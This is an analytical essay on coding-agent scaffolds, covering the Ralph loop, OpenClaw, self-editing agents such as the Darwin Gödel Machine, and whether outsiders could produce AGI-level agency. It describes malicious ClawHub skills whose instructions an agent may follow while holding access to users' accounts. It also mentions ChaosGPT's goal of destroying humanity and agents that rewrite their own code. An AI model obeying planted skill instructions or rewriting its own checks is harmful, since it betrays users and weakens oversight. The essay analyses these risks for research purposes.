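In June 2025, Geoffrey Huntley showed a group of about 15 programmers a coding agent that had kept working overnight while Huntley slept. Dex Horthy (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, who was there, dates Huntley's blog post about the technique to July. Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Its simplest form is one line of code:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

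Ralph sends the file PROMPT.md to a coding agent and restarts the agent with the same file every time it stops. The agent already contains the usual loop of commands and results, so Ralph is a second loop around that one.

The agent begins every round with an empty context window, and anything it needs from earlier rounds has to be in files. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley describes using the loop to build a programming language. A round goes roughly like this:

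1. The agent reads the specifications and a to-do list in order of priority.
2. It chooses the most important item and searches the existing code before changing anything.
3. It writes the code for that one item and runs the tests for it.
4. It updates the to-do list, adds anything it has learned about building the project to a file of advice, and saves its work in Git.
5. It stops, and the loop starts it again.

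BabyAGI and Ralph both work through a to-do list, but Ralph's agent can read all its earlier work, and a compiler or test catches some of its mistakes. Ralph also ran on models two years newer than BabyAGI's.

Huntley restarts the agent because results get worse as the context window fills, and he puts the usable window at about 170,000 tokens. If the specifications and to-do list take up 20,000 tokens and each item adds 30,000, a fresh agent starts each item at 20,000 tokens and finishes at 50,000. An agent that stays in one session reaches 170,000 after five items, and its prompt averages 95,000 tokens, compared with 35,000 with restarts. A restart also removes earlier mistakes from the prompt unless the agent wrote them into a file.

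A fresh agent doesn't remember earlier work, so it may search for an existing feature, miss it and write it again. To address this, Huntley added an instruction not to assume that anything was missing.

Huntley's main demonstration was Cursed, a programming language that replaces Go's keywords with Gen Z slang. Willison (2025) reports that Huntley made it by running Claude in a loop for three months. It came out in September 2025 and, according to Horthy, has a standard library and a compiler written in Cursed.

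The project took three months, and Huntley stepped in repeatedly during that time. Huntley watched the output for bad habits and changed the prompt to prevent them, deleted the to-do list many times, and sometimes woke up to code that no longer compiled. Once, compiler errors filled Claude's context window, so Huntley had Gemini turn them into a plan. Huntley also took a month to notice that the specifications defined one keyword twice, which had wasted a lot of work.

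Horthy had mixed results with the loop. A personal productivity program turned out badly because one loop had written the specifications, another had built from them, and Horthy hadn't read them. A six-hour clean-up of a website's code got good feedback, but it conflicted with other people's changes and the team never used it.

### How the laboratories adopted it

Horthy dates Anthropic's release of a Ralph plugin for Claude Code to December 2025. The project's history, copied on the code-hosting site GitCode, credits Huntley. It also shows that the plugin moved from an internal collection to the public one, so Anthropic's staff had a version before its customers did.

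The plugin keeps the agent running in one session instead of restarting it. When Claude is about to finish, a small program called a stop hook blocks the exit and sends the same prompt again. This continues until Claude writes an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Horthy objected that the plugin missed the point of Ralph, which is to divide the work among independent context windows rather than to run forever. The plugin works like the agent in the example above that reaches 170,000 tokens. Claude Code can then compact the history, but this may lose something important or preserve a mistake. However, an agent in a single session can see what it has just tried and doesn't have to read the specifications again.

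Nobody involved has published a test that settles this. Horthy and Huntley compared the two versions in a livestream on 1 January 2026, but five days later Horthy still hadn't checked whether either of the resulting programs worked. The plugin's instructions mention a $50,000 contract completed for $297 in API fees, but not how many hours the programmer spent on it or how good the result was.

Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page showed 196,527 installations in early December 2026. Like GitHub stars, installations are weak evidence that the plugin works well.

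The same directory lists Context7, a tool from the company Upstash that gives agents up-to-date programming documentation. Horthy first saw Context7 at the meetup where Huntley presented Ralph. The tool was already connecting to agents through MCP, the same laboratory's interface, when the laboratory added it to the directory.

OpenAI followed on 30 April 2026 with a /goal command for Codex. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the command as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Codex keeps working until it judges that it has reached the goal or has used up its token budget. It does this mainly by adding a prompt at the end of each turn, so /goal seems closer to Anthropic's plugin than to Huntley's restarts. OpenAI soon turned the feature on by default, as Vaughan (2026) recounts in *Goal Mode*.

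By June, Claude Code had a /goal command too. After every turn, a separate small model checks whether the agent has met the user's condition, so the agent that wrote the code doesn't decide when the work is finished. Osmani writes that the parts for such a loop now come with the products, but a year earlier anyone who wanted one had to write and maintain it themselves.

These loops still work much better for some jobs than for others. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) reports success with translating a program into another language and trying out ways to make code faster, but not with code that has to last. When something fails in one place, a model tends to add a defence there. Over many rounds, the program becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. This is one experienced programmer's judgement rather than a measurement, but benchmarks that only run tests would miss the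 problem.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, by developer Peter Steinberger, is an open-source scaffold for personal errands. The Next Web's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* describes an assistant that manages email and connects to the user's calendar and messaging services. It was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. The name Clawdbot was a play on Anthropic's Claude, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Hired the OpenClaw Guy* (2026).

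OpenClaw became famous in early 2026. By the middle of the year, researchers were using its name for a type of software. Liu and Han cite a paper that presents a benchmark for "OpenClaw-style" scaffolds.

OpenClaw's security problems appeared just as quickly. Users can extend the agent with skills, which are packages of instructions that it reads when it needs them. In February 2026, researchers found more than 400 malicious skills on ClawHub, the site where users share them, according to *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger is joining OpenAI*. Malicious skills are especially dangerous here because the agent may follow their instructions while it has access to the user's messages and accounts.

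Laboratories use skills too. The bibliography of *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) dates Anthropic's Agent Skills to 2025. By June 2026, Codex was using skill files with the same name as Anthropic's.

Steinberger announced on 15 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenClaw would stay open source in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenAI was already a sponsor of the project (MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*). Meta had reportedly made an offer as well.

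*OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes Steinberger's reasons for joining OpenAI. He next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he said would require more thought about safety and "access to the very latest models and research". Steinberger had reason to speak well of his new employer, but he had also built one of the best-known community scaffolds, and he thought the next step needed things a laboratory had and the community didn't.

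The project continued after its founder stopped working independently full-time. It had reached version 2.0 by the start of September. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes that version as a major update to installation, memory, skills and security, among other things.

The laboratories' coding products had by then gained some of the same features. Osmani writes that the Codex app runs prompts on a schedule and puts its findings in an inbox, that Claude Code can also run scheduled tasks, and that both can connect to outside services. The overlap doesn't show that anyone copied OpenClaw, since scheduling a program is an old idea.

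A laboratory may also have known that people would like an assistant with access to their email, but held back because of the risks. A hobbyist can release such a program with a warning, while a company with hundreds of millions of customers would be held responsible for any passwords stolen through it.

### What adoption proves

The table classifies each method by what it gave the model when it came out.

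| Method | First public version | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Gauthier, 2023 | Packaging | Programmers could already copy code to and from a chat window |
| Function calling | OpenAI, June 2023 | Elicitation, by training | Models could already write commands when asked, but less reliably |
| MCP | Anthropic, November 2024 | Packaging | Developers could already connect each tool by hand |
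| Ralph | Huntley, July 2025 | Addition | Files and restarts let work continue past one context window |
| Ralph plugin | Anthropic, December 2025 | Packaging | It made repeated prompting available as a command |
| OpenClaw | Steinberger, before February 2026 | Packaging | It joined existing models to existing services |

Some of these cases are hard to classify. MCP only makes it easier to connect a model to a tool, but the tool itself may well add an ability. OpenClaw's memory adds something to a model without a scaffold, but other scaffolds already had memory.

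Ralph is the outsiders' best case. Anthropic named Huntley, so there is no doubt about where it got the method, unlike with chain of thought. But adoption shows only that Anthropic found the method useful or saw that its customers wanted it. Anthropic may already have known that a restarted agent could continue from its files, since its engineers had built Claude Code and could restart it as easily as Huntley could. Ronacher calls the outer loop "not new" and recalls that programmers had used versions of it since Claude Code's early days.

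Huntley also didn't measure whether Ralph beat the best existing method. A test would give the same model the same long projects with and without restarts, and count the hours of human help in each case. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to credit Huntley with a useful method and a very effective demonstration, but not with proof of a previously unknown ability.

### How a scaffold's work moves into the weights

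Laboratories can also adopt a scaffold by training a model to behave as if the scaffold were there. They run the model in the scaffold on many tasks that a program can check, such as repairing code that fails a test. They then train it on the attempts that succeeded, as they had done with written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model will plan, search, test and correct itself with much less instruction.

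Researchers were already training models on records of agent runs on a small scale in 2023. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) lists two projects from that year, AgentTuning and FireAct, that trained small models on records of GPT-4 acting as an agent. In the paper's own experiment, models trained on their runs in an improved scaffold could keep the benefit after the scaffold was removed, depending on the model's size. By March 2026, Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* named the ability to scale up agent training as the central advance behind a new coding model.

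A model trained in a scaffold can become dependent on it. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four open models with about 30 billion parameters, along with the models they came from, on SWE-bench Verified. Most public training data comes from OpenHands, the first scaffold in the table.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before agent training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
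| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before agent training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Liu and Han summarise this study as a loss of up to 29 points, which is how far the Nebius model fell between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego fell by 44 points in OpenCode, but this was because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most runs contained no usable action. LangChain's users had the same problem in 2023, though here it was caused by training.

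Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training caused the dependence on the scaffold, because the original models' scores varied less. Their scores did vary less in percentage points, but not in proportion. The original Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, while the trained Nebius model kept 41%. The trained models also beat their originals in 11 of the 12 comparisons outside OpenHands, so most of them learned something general about repairing code as well as habits specific to one scaffold.

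The same researchers then tried to train a model to plan, starting with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It solved 42.8% of the tasks in Claude Code, 48.2% when asked to write a plan first, and 57.8% when given plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Planning alone doesn't explain the last gain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code and may have worked out much of the solution.

Next they trained the model on 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7, each with a plan followed by the repair. The trained model solved 52.8% in Claude Code without writing a separate plan, somewhat more than the planning step had achieved. But the runs had all come from Claude Code, and most of the 10-point gain did not carry over to other scaffolds. Without a separate plan, the model gained 3.8 points in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, which is small enough to be noise. It may also have learned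 skills other than planning from GLM-4.7.

Models from better-funded companies seem to depend less on a particular scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carry over well between scaffolds and attributes this to training on varied tools and formats. Variety can't be the whole explanation, since Nex-N1 was also trained on many formats and its score still fell to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

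Liu and Han provide some independent support. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out differences of more than 2 points between scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although the same model had shown a large gap on their hardest coding tasks. They also found that DeepSeek's own scaffold gave the model's predecessor no visible advantage. It solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks there, compared with 19 to 23 in other companies' scaffolds.

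As models learn these habits, scaffolds need to do less. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used a simple ReAct loop and focused on making the scaffold carry out each model's intended actions. In 61 of 66 cases, the models matched or beat their developers' published scores, within the margin of error. The paper recommends adapting the tools to how each family of models was trained.

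An old scaffold can even hinder a model. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a model that, after further training, finished a household task in the ALFWorld text game in 14 turns without a scaffold. Inside a scaffold from an earlier stage of training, it used all 50 turns without finishing. The scaffold hadn't recorded that an object was clean, although the game had confirmed it. Further training doesn't always improve a model, though. In the same experiment, the success rate without the scaffold fell from 82.5% to 48.0% between two versions of the model.

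Outsiders can do this kind of training too, at least with small open models. Thangarajah and colleagues, from Huawei Canada and Queen's University, needed only 576 runs and published the runs and the trained weights. But nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can change the weights of their closed models without the company's permission. A hobbyist who discovers a better way to run one of those models can publish it as a scaffold, and the company can train the same behaviour into the next version.

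## Whether AGI-level agency could begin with a community scaffold

Since 2023, some people have argued that a good model could reach AGI-level agency, working for weeks on open-ended goals without human rescue, if it had a better scaffold, and that somebody outside the laboratories might write one. Their argument has three premises:

1. Released models hold abilities that nobody has brought out yet.
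2. Scaffolds cost little to build.
3. A great many people are trying.

If all three are true, an outsider may reach the threshold before any laboratory does. The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that a scaffold can supply whatever the model still lacks and that laboratories will not get there first with newer models.

*The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 essay, gives an early version of the argument. Models like GPT-4 could solve many short problems but were bad at carrying out long plans, and the essay warns that a scaffold might suddenly close this gap. Most scaffolds accept any model, so GPT-5 might be fairly harmless by itself but dangerous once somebody plugged it into a good scaffold. A model that could program well might even write better scaffolds for itself, which would not take much computing power.

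### What cheap methods are worth in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides the best support for the idea that inexpensive changes can matter a lot. It reviews prompts, scaffolds, tools, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Because a 10-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a knowledge test, the paper estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain.

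Suppose that a model trained with compute C scores p, and that a new method raises its score to p*. If a model without the method needs compute C′ to reach p*, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, chain of thought raised the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling the model to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so chain of thought helped more on that test than a roughly ninefold (540/62) increase in training compute.

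| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Toolformer (a model trained to use tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| A trained checker that picks one of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | over 10 on programming | none | 80 |
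| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and ratings) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods they surveyed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could afford. One percent of that would be $500,000, and 0.01% would be $5,000, which many people could find.

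These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had chosen the benchmarks. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which makes chain of thought look better than it should, and newer models showed smaller gains. One of their formulas gave a gain of 1,200,000 for a combination of methods on a mathematics benchmark. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. A large number can mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test.

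The gains are also narrower than those from more training compute, which improves a model at most things. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Combining methods probably gives less than the product of their separate gains, but Davidson and colleagues had too little data to measure this. Their review is from 2023, and laboratories now train models to reason and use tools before release, so an outsider who adds "think step by step" today does not get a ninefold gain.

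Davidson and colleagues also left open who tends to discover these methods, but the affiliations on the original papers give a partial answer. Of the 16 entries in their summary table, 11 came wholly or mainly from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta, and two came from Microsoft. One was joint work by Princeton and Google DeepMind. Only two, LATS and a programming method called Parsel, came from universities alone. This count is based on papers, so chain of thought is listed under Google, and the GPT-3 users who found it earlier are left out.

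All three entries with a large academic share are scaffolds, and the measure works worst for scaffolds. A model without a scaffold can't browse the web or run code at all, so no amount of extra training compute would match a scaffold that lets it do so. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for two of the three. The review is good evidence that cheap methods can greatly improve a model, but gives little reason to think that outsiders find most of them.

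### What people expected from agents in 2023

AutoGPT alarmed many people who worried about AI. Within days of its release, someone gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It made no progress, but it showed that someone would deliberately build a dangerous agent if it ever became easy.

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, described AutoGPT's promise in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. Herd expected the internet to be full of language-model bots "thinking" and acting within a year, and expected that anyone would be able to start a "dumb AGI" that would get smarter over time.

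In a follow-up, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd explained why loops and memory might be much more useful together than separately. A bare model resembles a person with excellent automatic language skills who cannot remember past events, keep to a goal or notice when an approach is failing. Memory helps more if the agent can also decide which memories are relevant, and checking progress helps more if the agent can remember what it has tried. Because this work needed little computing power, Herd expected individuals and small businesses to contribute to progress on AGI. Herd also warned that larger models might overtake the approach.

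A later review of the forecast, apparently by Herd, says that progress was slower than expected. Step-by-step reasoning worked less well by default than Herd had expected, and models needed special training, as in OpenAI's o1, to improve at it. Agents also had trouble reading web pages until laboratories gave them vision. Outsiders could write Herd's loop, but the training and the vision came from companies that build models. The review still predicts that the first transformative AGIs will be agents built on language models.

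thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomed AutoGPT because it was so weak. People were certain to turn models into agents sooner or later, so it was better to start with models that could do little damage. If everybody waited, the first real agents might run on a far more capable model and give no warning. Weak agents would fail in public and give people "fire alarms" and chances to correct their mistakes. One proposed alarm was an agent that could make money by itself, after paying its costs.

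Sarah Constantin argued that a dangerous agent would need an understanding of cause and effect and a way to keep its goals as its picture of the world changed, and that neither was close. Mowshowitz replied that wrappers could supply the stable goals, at least as well as humans do, if "the whole internet" tinkered with them for years.

*The Agency Overhang* draws the opposite conclusion from the same worry. It recommends that companies stop training more powerful models, that researchers study under secure conditions agents built on weak models, and that nobody publish results about what agents can do. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on models that only make plans for people, a policy closer to Mowshowitz's.

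Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped start the evaluation group that became METR, estimated the trade-off in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). If companies spend billions on training models and only millions on agents, a small extra investment in agents could later cause a big jump. Improving agents now uses up some of those easy gains. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on, and that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. The gain and loss would then cancel out (0.5 × 2 = 1), and Christiano was unsure whether the net effect was good or bad. He was also sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown ranging from 0 to 0.9 days.

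Christiano was also sceptical that particular discoverers matter much. Several people came up with chain of thought independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and according to Christiano, people inside OpenAI had discussed the idea before the company trained GPT-3. His account weakens the case that OpenAI missed the idea, but it is one former employee's recollection, and people there could have discussed the idea without knowing that a model could use it. He thought tools like AutoGPT had caught on before they worked, and expected slow, detailed work on particular products to matter more than general inventions.

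A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's post doubted that agents would keep relying on steps laid out by humans. They expected laboratories to use reinforcement learning on complicated tasks until the models did the work of an agent by themselves, which is largely what happened.

More recently, LessWrong users argued about whether an overhang still exists. One side said that people consistently underestimate it and that learning to prompt well still brings huge gains. On this view, a safety tester who finds nothing dangerous in a model today can rely on that result only if they are better at elicitation than everyone who will work with the model over the next several years. The other side answered that METR had worked hard on its own scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for a better model.

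For programming, the evidence favours the second side, since newer models have raised scores far more than swapping one good scaffold for another has. But one of the sceptics conceded that the success of reasoning models showed earlier models had contained a lot of ability that only further training brought out. Some of the overhang may therefore be real but out of reach for anyone who can't change the weights.

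### How the premises stand in late 2026

Outsiders have found abilities in several released models that the makers had not shown, but they found them in puzzles and contest mathematics, where results are easy to check. Finding a puzzle's rule once in thousands of attempts is very different from running a research project for a month. Nobody has shown that a released model has a hidden ability to do the latter, but it hasn't been ruled out either, because few people have paid for month-long tests.

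A scaffold could make up for an unreliable model if it caught enough mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake once every eight working hours on average, at random. Its chance of getting through two working weeks (80 hours) without one is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. The table shows how that chance changes if the scaffold catches and repairs some of these mistakes.

| Share of ruinous mistakes caught | Average time between uncaught mistakes | Chance of two clean weeks |
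|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 0.005% |
| Half | 16 hours | 0.7% |
| 90% | 80 hours | 37% |
| 99% | 800 hours | 90% |

A scaffold that caught 90% of a model's mistakes would help as much as training the model to make a tenth as many, so mathematically the improvement could come from either. In practice, mistakes are hard to catch in most open-ended work because it has nothing like a software test or a proof checker. If an agent spends two weeks on the wrong research question, usually nothing will alert it to the mistake, and a second copy of the same model may well share its misjudgment.

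So far, training has reduced mistakes more dependably than prompts and loops have. *AI in 2025*, a review by the safety group FAR.AI, notes that people had been prompting models for chains of thought since early 2022, while heavy training for better reasoning arrived only in September 2024. In the more than two and a half years between, outsiders did not get similar reliability out of prompts and loops. They can fine-tune small open models on a few hundred successful runs, but they lack the computing power and the huge supply of checkable tasks used to train the leading models.

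Writing a scaffold is still cheap, but testing it on tasks that take weeks is expensive. A developer needs about 80 runs of each scaffold to tell one that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time. For tasks that would take a skilled person two weeks, that means 160 runs of two-week tasks. Even at only $500 per run in model calls, the comparison costs $80,000, and somebody then has to judge the results. A hobbyist can test a scaffold for short coding tasks over a weekend, but not one for AGI-level agency, so a developer who happened to build a working one might have no way of knowing it.

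Many people are trying to build AGI-level agency with community scaffolds, but most of them use the same few models and have to wait for laboratories to release new ones. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, and they use AI for a growing share of their own research. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, also come from laboratories. Those laboratories are Chinese, and their models are some months behind the best closed ones.

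The head start can be written as a simple inequality. Measure a scaffold's benefit in months of model progress, meaning how long one would have to wait for a new model that does equally well with an ordinary loop. Let s be the benefit of the outsider's scaffold, l the benefit of the laboratory's own, and r the number of months by which the outsider's model is older than the laboratory's newest. The outsider is ahead only if

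s − l > r.

Suppose an outsider's scaffold is worth six months of model progress, the laboratory's own is worth three, and the laboratory has been using its next model for two months. The outsider is then one month ahead. If the outsider instead uses an open-weight model five months behind the laboratory's newest, they are two months behind. In practice r is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are ahead.

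New models also make old scaffolds obsolete. This is only a limited objection, because the first scaffold to reach AGI-level agency would have to work only once, before the next model arrived. Still, it means outsiders keep losing their accumulated work, while laboratories can train useful behaviour into the weights and build on it.

The inequality also shows how an outsider could win. If a laboratory doesn't try, because of the cost or the risk, l is zero. OpenClaw may have had such an opening. The more careful the laboratories are about letting agents run alone, the more likely somebody else is to do it first with a released model.

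### Letting a model design the scaffold

Automated design is the route most favourable to outsiders. If a model can invent and test scaffolds, a small team can try thousands of designs without thousands of people or any training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from systems that improve by updating the model. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo, but the benefits of changing the model last longer.

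*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, introduced a simple version. A "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new design in words, and writes it as a Python function. It reviews the design twice to check that it is new. The scaffold tests the new agent on sample questions, gives the meta agent up to five chances to repair errors, and adds the result to the archive before repeating the cycle.

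The archive was a weak point. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compared the original method, which shows the meta agent every earlier design, with two alternatives. One showed it only the seven hand-written starting agents, and the other only the seven best agents so far. The table gives scores on new questions, averaged over three runs.

| What the meta agent saw | Reading (DROP) | Mathematics (MGSM) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Average |
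|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search: best hand-written agent | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| Every earlier design | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the hand-written agents | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

The search improved on the hand-written agents, but it worked better when it was given none of its earlier discoveries than when it was given all of them. Most of the gain therefore came from making many separate attempts rather than from building on earlier ones. El and colleagues also found that the designed agents cost more to run and became cheaper per correct answer on only two of the four datasets, after about 15,000 questions.

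The Darwin Gödel Machine lets the agent edit itself. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of coding agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
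2. The parent reads the logs of its own failures and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten, and archives it if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long histories, and a step for reviewing their own work. Versions that kept no archive, or whose self-editing ability stayed fixed, did worse.

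The 30-point rise with a frozen model is weaker evidence of a large hidden ability than it seems, because the starting agent was deliberately basic. Anthropic had already reported 49.0% for the same version of Claude in a simple scaffold that its staff wrote by hand. The comparison is rough, because the Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents in stages to save money. Still, the search seems to have matched good human designers without surpassing them.

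In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the program also rewrite its meta agent, the part that decides what to improve. They tested it on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on writing the reward rules that teach a simulated robot to move. Its accuracy on papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. But it started at zero only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so a coin toss would be a fairer baseline. With a fixed meta agent, as in ADAS, the program typically stayed at zero. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from 71%.

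The most interesting result is that the improvements carried over to a new task. The researchers gave a third task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, to the improved improvers from the first two. These produced much better graders, while the original improver produced almost none. One reason is that the improved versions had learned to keep records of what they had tried and how well it had worked. The researchers say this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, since the models, tasks and scoring method all stayed fixed.

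*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a scaffold's code, archive and self-editing rules as data that a program changes. If the model and everything else the agent can consult stay fixed, one unchanging program with access to the same resources could simulate the whole history of self-editing. Editing therefore can't let the agent solve a class of problems that no program with those resources could solve. This result doesn't address speed or reliability, which matter most in practice, and the limit no longer applies if the agent learns new facts from the world.

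Academics still lead in publishing this kind of work. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 recent methods, many of them from universities in China, North America and Saudi Arabia, and reports that a full run of one early system cost only about $15. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to make the search less wasteful by running the same agent on several tasks and looking for failures that recur, because a single failure may be an accident unrelated to the design.

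But the method favours outsiders less than it appears to. A laboratory can run the same search with a better model, and several of the *Hyperagents* researchers did their work at Meta. Automated design also needs a score to optimise. The self-editing programs of the 1980s had the same problem. Ren and colleagues recall that one of them, EURISKO, depended heavily on its user to reject bad ideas. Testing 80 new agents on ten tasks each takes 800 attempts. That is affordable when each task is a coding exercise of a few minutes, but 800 two-week projects would cost far more than a hobbyist has, and no program can yet grade such projects reliably.

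### Originating, noticing and spreading

"Beginning outside the laboratories" could describe three quite different events, and they have different consequences for who controls AGI.

For AGI-level agency to begin with a community scaffold, an outsider would have to write a scaffold that makes it possible for the first time anywhere. The same model would have to fail in the laboratory's best scaffold, and no laboratory could already have an unreleased system that does as well. Nothing in the record comes close to this. The Ralph loop and the puzzle scaffolds made existing models more useful, but for work that was much shorter, narrower or more closely supervised. It could still happen if checking open-ended work reliably turned out to depend on a clever design that nobody had thought of.

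If AGI-level agency began with a community scaffold, it would be very hard to limit control over AGI to a few people or organizations. Governments would not detect it by monitoring large training runs, a weakness that Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Anyone could copy the scaffold once its author published it. The company that owned the model could still look for the scaffold's pattern of requests and block the accounts sending them. If the model were open-weight, nobody could block its use this way, and anyone who could rent the necessary computers could build the system.

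More likely, a laboratory will train a model that is already capable of AGI-level agency, and an outsider will be the first to notice, after giving the model an ordinary loop, a large budget and a goal that the laboratory never tested. GPT-3's users discovered its step-by-step reasoning in a similar way. Laboratories can't test every use before a release, and they have the least reason to test uses that are costly or look reckless.

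The laboratory would then have built AGI without knowing it, though if the model was closed, it would still control who could use it. Its mistake would have been to release the model because of results from tests that were too easy. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best available scaffolds and applying safety measures early, while the measured abilities are still well below the dangerous level. This safety margin has to cover whatever users might discover after the release, and it has to be larger for an open-weight model because the laboratory can't withdraw it.

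Communities are best at spreading capabilities. A laboratory would build and announce the first AGI-level agent, and outsiders would make it cheaper, connect it to more services and get it running on other models. AutoGPT and OpenClaw both brought abilities that models already had to large numbers of people within weeks. If open-weight models remain only some months behind the leading models, outsiders could have their own version within a year.

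In that case the community would not affect who builds AGI first, but it would greatly affect how long the first builder remains the only one. The laboratories' lead would give a government only a few months to prepare, unless it restricted the release of open weights. Some of the people who copied the agent would be like the person who made ChaosGPT.
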